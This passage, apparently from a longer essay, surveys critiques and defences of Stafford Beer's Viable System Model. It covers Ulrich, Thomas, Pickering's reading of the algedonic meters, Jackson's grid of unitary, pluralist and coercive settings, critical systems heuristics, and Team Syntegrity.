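Thomas also argues that the VSM is value-free. Science studies regularities in nature, which differ from the rules that people make and enforce. If viable systems form a class that science can describe, the model describes how they work and "can't be held to account" for what a government does with it. But Thomas is unsure whether they form such a class. He finds it hard to imagine an observation that would refute the VSM as an account of social organisations, because so many other circumstances affect whether an organisation survives.

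Even if the condition holds, the argument supports much of Ulrich's case, because a value-free model has to take its ends from outside, as he had said. The two men disagree about whether this is a fault. Thomas thinks a scientific model should not prescribe ends, just as a textbook on bridges need not specify where to build one. But Ulrich was judging the VSM as a guide to designing institutions, and Beer did offer it as one. An engineer who designs a bridge for a particular town has to ask who needs to cross the river. The textbook comparison may be a defence of the five functions in the abstract, but not of Cybersyn, whose designers had to choose indices and time limits for real factories.

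Ulrich had also argued that knowledge and will are inseparable, so systems theorists should examine the values in their own theories. Thomas replies by citing the philosopher Karl Popper, who doubted that people can rid themselves of prejudice through self-examination and trusted democratic institutions instead. This is a fair warning against expecting too much from reflection, but Ulrich had also complained about the lack of democratic institutions at the factory level.

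Thomas applies a second idea of Popper's to Allende. Popper wanted to replace the question "Who should rule?" with the question of how to keep bad rulers from doing too much damage. He called a state politically free if the majority can change the government without bloodshed. Allende sat in the senate from 1945 to 1970 and lost three presidential elections before he won one, and Thomas reasonably concludes that he was no enemy of democracy. But Popper's question was about bad rulers, and Ulrich worried about what such a ruler could do with Cybersyn.

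Beckford admits that an autocrat could use the VSM in the short term, but argues that the resulting system would not be viable. Its members would not share its identity, they would pursue their own goals, and the centre would exhaust itself policing them. He cites the French and Russian revolutions and the economic weakness of the communist bloc. Autocracies do have these troubles, but many last for decades. The military government that overthrew Allende stayed in power until 1990, and people who suffer under such a regime gain little from knowing that it will eventually fail.

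### The algedonic meters

Pickering makes the most direct attempt to show that a viable system can be purposeful. He points to the meter for television viewers that Beer described in a March 1972 paper, separate from the plans for industry. Beer noticed that a government could speak to the people at length on television, while the people could answer only through slow channels such as elections. He proposed giving a sample of viewers a dial to turn towards "happy" or "unhappy" as they watched. The studio would add up the readings and display the total on the screen, so the politician would see the reaction and the viewers would see how he responded.

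Beer preferred these algedonic meters to opinion polls, because whoever writes a poll's questions limits the possible answers. A wordless dial might reveal a wish no pollster had thought of, for example if the needle swung from indifference to delight when a politician floated a wild idea. Pickering concludes that with such meters any organisation could discover its own ends, and that Ulrich was wrong about the VSM "at least in principle".

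Beer's son Simon, an electrical engineer, built ten meters for a trial, wired them in a loop to one large dial that showed the total, and took them to Chile. A group of fifteen friends tried them out and quickly learned to rig the result, plotting to throw the lecturer off by switching between approval and disapproval. Beer decided that the design needed more research, and the government never introduced the meters. Pickering imagines a less playful version, in which a party tells its supporters to signal unhappiness whatever an opponent says.

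The difficulty would remain even if everyone used the dial honestly. If five of the ten people turn their dials fully to "happy" and five fully to "unhappy", the total is neutral, the same as if all ten were bored, so an evenly divided country would look like an indifferent one. Users also can't give reasons with the dial, and they can only react to what somebody else has put on the screen. The members of a purposeful system, in Ulrich's sense, deliberate about its ends, so they need to be able to give reasons and make proposals. Pickering himself accepts that Beer did not seriously address how goals could be formed from below until his later work on Team Syntegrity, a procedure for group discussion without a chair.

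Beer's justification for the meters fits Ulrich's reading better than Pickering's. In the proposal, which Beckford quotes, Beer warned that unanswered pressures could lead to agitation and revolt and "may overthrow governments". He meant the meters to provide "convenient and legal outlets" for these pressures. A government that watched the dial and adjusted its policies in time would probably be more popular and more stable, and many viewers might be better off. But the viewers would be helping the government correct its course, while the people in the studio would still choose what to propose.

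## Michael Jackson and critical systems thinkers on pluralism and power

From the 1980s, Michael Jackson, a systems theorist at the University of Hull, asked what kind of situation the VSM suits, rather than accusing Beer of designing a tyranny. On this approach, the model could be an excellent guide for a firm whose members agree on what they want but a poor one for a country whose citizens disagree.

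### A grid of methods and situations

Jackson's classification came out of a dispute among systems practitioners. "Hard" methods use objective models to find the best means to a known end, while "soft" methods help people with different outlooks understand one another. Dwivedi and Midgley write in *Festschrift for Mike Jackson* that by the early 1980s the two camps had almost no common ground. In 1984 Jackson and his colleague Paul Keys argued that hard methods work better when the people involved agree about the problem and the purpose, and soft methods work better when they don't.

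Jackson and Keys sorted situations by their complexity and by the relations among the participants. In a unitary setting people share goals, and in a pluralist setting they differ but can compromise. Combining these two settings with two levels of complexity gave a grid of four boxes. In 1987 Jackson added coercive settings, where power holds the participants together, which brought the grid to six boxes. A third level of complexity brought it to nine in 2019.

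A textile industry could fall under any of the three headings. It is unitary if the ministry, managers and weavers all want to end a shortage of cloth. It is pluralist if the weavers care more about learning to run the mills but would accept shorter assemblies in return for a seat on the board. It is coercive if the ministry can dismiss anyone who objects.

In 1991 Jackson and Robert Flood, another systems theorist, recommended the VSM for complex-unitary settings, where people agree about goals or can easily come to agree. Espinosa (2023), one of the model's leading advocates, describes it in similar terms, listing "shared ethos, purpose, processes, and technologies" among the conditions that help an organisation cope with change.

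Jackson also called the VSM functionalist. In social theory, a functionalist explains the parts of a society by what they contribute to how the whole works. If weavers stop their looms to hold assemblies, a functionalist asks what the assemblies do for morale and output. Other theorists would ask what the assemblies mean to the weavers, or who has the power to forbid them. Jackson complained that the VSM deals with the first kind of question and neglects the others.

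Dwivedi and Midgley describe the grid as an account of what each method assumes, though many readers took it as a guide to choosing one. Using it to choose a method is difficult because somebody has to decide which box a situation belongs in. A minister may see people working together where the weavers see people afraid for their jobs, and it is usually the minister who hires the consultant.

The grid fits Cybersyn fairly well. Chile during the October 1972 strike was close to the coercive end. The telex network helped officials and factories that already wanted production to continue, but it did nothing to settle the conflict with the truck owners.

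### What Jackson credits to Beer and what he finds missing

Jackson defended Beer on several points in his 1988 article *An Appreciation of Stafford Beer's 'Viable System' Viewpoint on Managerial Practice*. He answered the complaint that the VSM rests on misplaced analogies with machines and bodies by distinguishing management cybernetics, which depends on such analogies, from organisational cybernetics, which does without them and recognises the role of the observer. He classed the VSM as organisational cybernetics. Beckford reports that Jackson also called the objection that variety is a poor measure "obviously misplaced".

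Jackson thought the great strength of Beer's viable system model was that it could improve "the steering capacities of organisations and societies", which soft methods were not equipped to do. He read it as a set of structural laws that apply "once a particular identity and purpose have been chosen". People can also use the model before they choose, to compare what different identities would require. A textile industry could compare the channels and limits it would need as a producer of cheap cloth with those it would need as a school for worker-managers, though its members would still have to choose between the two.

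Jackson accepted that the VSM has a place for individuals in principle, but wanted it to address satisfying work more explicitly. Beer wrote a lot about autonomy, but in the VSM it belongs to operating units, so a mill can be free of ministry interference while its weavers each repeat one task all day under a strict foreman.

The VSM also has little to offer people who disagree about ends, since the bargaining between Systems Three and Four covers only plans. It does not protect these people if a powerful few decide the ends. Flood and Ewart Carson collected the criticisms made by Jackson, Ulrich and others, including the "clear autocratic implications" of using the model in practice.

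Beckford uses Jackson's classification to defend the VSM. If the model is meant for settings with general agreement, and an autocracy by definition lacks such agreement, then an autocrat is misusing the model. This gives a scrupulous consultant a reason to refuse the job, but it doesn't stop the autocrat from hiring someone else.

Jackson's opinion of Beer's work improved over time. In *Signposts to Critical Systems Thinking and Practice* (1993), he weighed the strengths and weaknesses of organisational cybernetics alongside those of soft and emancipatory approaches. His 2003 book *Systems Thinking* (reviewed by Mann, 2004) classed the VSM as a method for pursuing goals and staying viable, and Beer's Team Syntegrity as a method for ensuring fairness. For his 2019 book, *Critical Systems Thinking and the Management of Complexity*, he tried to "inhabit" each method and believe in it during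 the weeks he spent writing about it. In 2023 he compared Beer's theory of organisation with that of Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian forerunner of systems thinking. *Revisiting the Viable System Model as an emancipatory systems approach* (Espinosa, 2025) agrees that Jackson has become more supportive of both the VSM and Team Syntegrity. His way of judging methods changed less, since the grid in his 2019 book still sorts settings into unitary, pluralist and coercive.

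### Combining methods

Jackson belonged to a small group that coined the name "critical systems thinking" in the late 1980s. Its members took the word "critical" from the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who wanted to free people from unjust conditions. Smith and Midgley (2024), in *Accommodation and critique*, explain that Jackson's group found both hard and soft systems thinking, the two older traditions, naive about power. Hard methods left power with managers and expert modellers, while soft methods assumed that everyone could speak freely. Checkland, who had attacked Beer in 1980, was the leading soft systems thinker, so the group was criticising him as well.

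Critical systems thinkers proposed combining methods, so that one could cover what another left out. In 1988 Jackson recommended that practitioners examine a client's brief with the people it affects, and consider who holds power, before choosing a method. In 1991 Flood and Jackson turned the idea into a procedure called total systems intervention. Participants first look at the organisation through several metaphors, such as a machine, a brain or a political system. They then choose a main method, with others in support, and put the results into practice. If people in a mill disagree about its purpose, they might start with a soft method and use the VSM once they have a purpose to organise around.

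The book sold well over 20,000 copies, although Jackson later called it flawed in some important respects. Tsoukas (1993), in *The road to emancipation*, focused his criticism on Flood and Jackson because he thought nobody else had tried to put critical systems thinking into practice so systematically. A group of Venezuelan systems thinkers objected that the school was conservative because the accommodations it seeks, next steps that people can live with although they still disagree, leave existing structures in place. Smith and Midgley reply that criticism without any accommodation paralyses action.

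Critical systems thinking also has trouble with coercive situations, the ones that matter most to Beer's critics. Jackson's 2003 book included a chapter on postmodern methods for questioning claims to a single truth and bringing out suppressed voices. He dropped the chapter in 2019, having come to see these methods as "a retreat from the problems posed by complex-coercive situations". Chile in 1972 was such a situation. Jackson's classification gives a good reason not to rely on the VSM alone there, but it is less clear what he would have used instead.

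### Four questions about a hospital pool

In 1983, Ulrich followed his critique of Beer with his own method, critical systems heuristics. It starts from the observation that every plan rests on boundary judgements, decisions about whose interests and what knowledge count. Ulrich wrote twelve questions to expose these judgements, covering motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. People ask each question about both how things are and how they ought to be. *Critical Systems Tools to Support Collaborative Practice* presents the scheme as a way to make power, marginalisation and inclusion "discussable".

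In *New Horizons for VSM*, Cooper (2024) describes a case that shows what Ulrich's questions add. A hospital that needed space planned to close its hydrotherapy pool. Local people used the pool to relieve chronic pain, but senior managers and a clinician said there was no medical evidence that it helped. Cooper's VSM diagnosis was that System Three had no effective conversation with these clients. The table applies four of the questions to the case, with answers the pool's users might have given about how things ought to be.

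| Question | How things were | How they ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Patients who would use the new facilities | Those patients and the pool's users |
| Who decides? | Senior managers | Managers, staff and users together |
| Who supplies the expertise? | A clinician who saw no medical evidence | Clinicians, physiotherapists and users who know what eases their pain |
| Who speaks for those affected? | A pressure group, through the local press | Users with a place in the discussion |

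The VSM diagnosis and Ulrich's questions lead to different remedies. If the fault is a missing channel between System Three and its clients, the managers could fix it by inviting and reading comments, and still close the pool. The VSM treats clients as part of the organisation's environment, so managers can complete a diagnosis without anyone asking whether clients should share in the decision, which Ulrich asks in his second question.

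The local member of parliament set up a group that included users, physiotherapists, an outside consultant and the new chief executive. They agreed on a solution that used facilities elsewhere. Cooper, who is sympathetic to the VSM, concludes that the balance of power had to change before the dialogue could work. Ulrich's questions could have shown the users what to demand, but they needed a politician with enough standing to get the managers to talk to them.

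### Team Syntegrity

Beer's own answer to the problem of forming goals was Team Syntegrity, which he set out in *Beyond Dispute* (1994). He based it on the icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces. Each of its thirty edges stands for a person, and each of its twelve corners stands for a topic.

Thirty people meet for several days to discuss a broad opening question, such as what their industry should be for. They write down the issues they think important and together reduce them to twelve topics. Each person is assigned one edge of an icosahedron, whose twelve corners represent the topics, and joins the teams for the two topics at the ends of that edge. Since five edges meet at every corner, each team has five members. Everyone also acts as a critic in two other teams. The teams usually meet three times, revising their conclusions as people bring in ideas from other teams.

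The geometry connects the teams, which a chair or a head office might otherwise do. Each team shares one member with each of five neighbouring teams, and even teams at opposite corners are only three people apart. No participant is more central than any other. If a weaver proposes in one team that the mills should train their own managers, the idea can reach every other team without passing through a centre.

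This is a large advance on Beer's television meters because participants propose the topics themselves and give reasons. Jackson nevertheless judged it "simple, and somewhere in the middle between pluralist and coercive", in a remark Espinosa quotes. The middle position seems about right. The rules stop a minister from dominating thirty people in a room, but they can't make him attend or carry out what the group decides. Somebody also has to choose the thirty, and in an industry with thousands of weavers, that choice may matter more than anything the participants do afterwards.

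Clark, Brocklesby and Elias (2025), in *Enhancing collaborative advantage through critical systems thinking*, have since combined the procedure with the VSM in a social policy partnership between organisations from different sectors. They began by observing that users of the VSM get little guidance on handling multiple perspectives or marginalisation. The combination helped participants think about improving viability in an integrated way, and the two methods reinforced each other.

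Clark and her colleagues also recommended that, before a diagnosis begins, the organisers establish what the system does and whether it has the VSM's functions, so that they can choose participants more sensibly. They identified four ways people can become marginalised in such projects. A single intervention can't show how the partnership would have fared with the VSM alone, but the results suggest that a fair discussion procedure does not by itself ensure that the right people take part.

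### The model and its users

Espinosa argues that Beer and his followers have answered several of Jackson's original criticisms. She points to newer methods and to applications in politicised settings with many stakeholders, and reads the VSM as emancipatory. She would like critics to be supportive and creative as well as critical. Some of this newer work directly addresses Jackson's concerns. Sydelko, Midgley and Espinosa combined the VSM with an examination of boundary judgements in a project on organised crime and gangs in Chicago. In *Designing interagency responses to wicked problems* (2024), they turned the model into a board game so that participants could design an organisation together.

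Beckford adds that people at the top often resist the VSM because it threatens their position. This counts against the idea that it simply serves the powerful. But he also notes that these people are responsible for carrying out the changes, so they can block the parts they dislike. For example, a ministry might adopt the daily figures but never apply the rule of least intervention.

Harwood (2019), in *A question of interpretation*, defends the VSM more radically. He treats it as a convention that helps people talk about their organisation, not as a picture of how the organisation really is. He was answering Smith and Shaw, who had devised thirteen questions to test whether a method helps groups to structure a problem. For the VSM, they answered yes to four. Harwood answers yes to all thirteen, including whether the model can express participants' own views of the world and whether participants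 can take part in building it.

On this reading, a minister and a weaver could each draw the mill as a viable system and compare the diagrams to find where they disagree. That would help in a pluralist setting. But several of Harwood's answers depend on what the user decides to do. He allows that an expert may build the model alone from other people's accounts, and he says that whether it preserves their different contributions "depends on how the VSM is used".

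Every method depends partly on its users, and a manager could also run one of Checkland's soft methods as a sham. But Checkland's instructions require users to explore different viewpoints, so a manager who skips this is departing from the method. Harwood concedes that Beer left the assumptions about how to use the VSM unclear and that later writers such as Espejo and Espinosa developed them. The defence therefore works well for the practice these writers have built around the model, but less well for the VSM as Beer published it. A consultant could follow Beer's version and competently diagnose a textile mill without asking the weavers what they wanted the mill to be.
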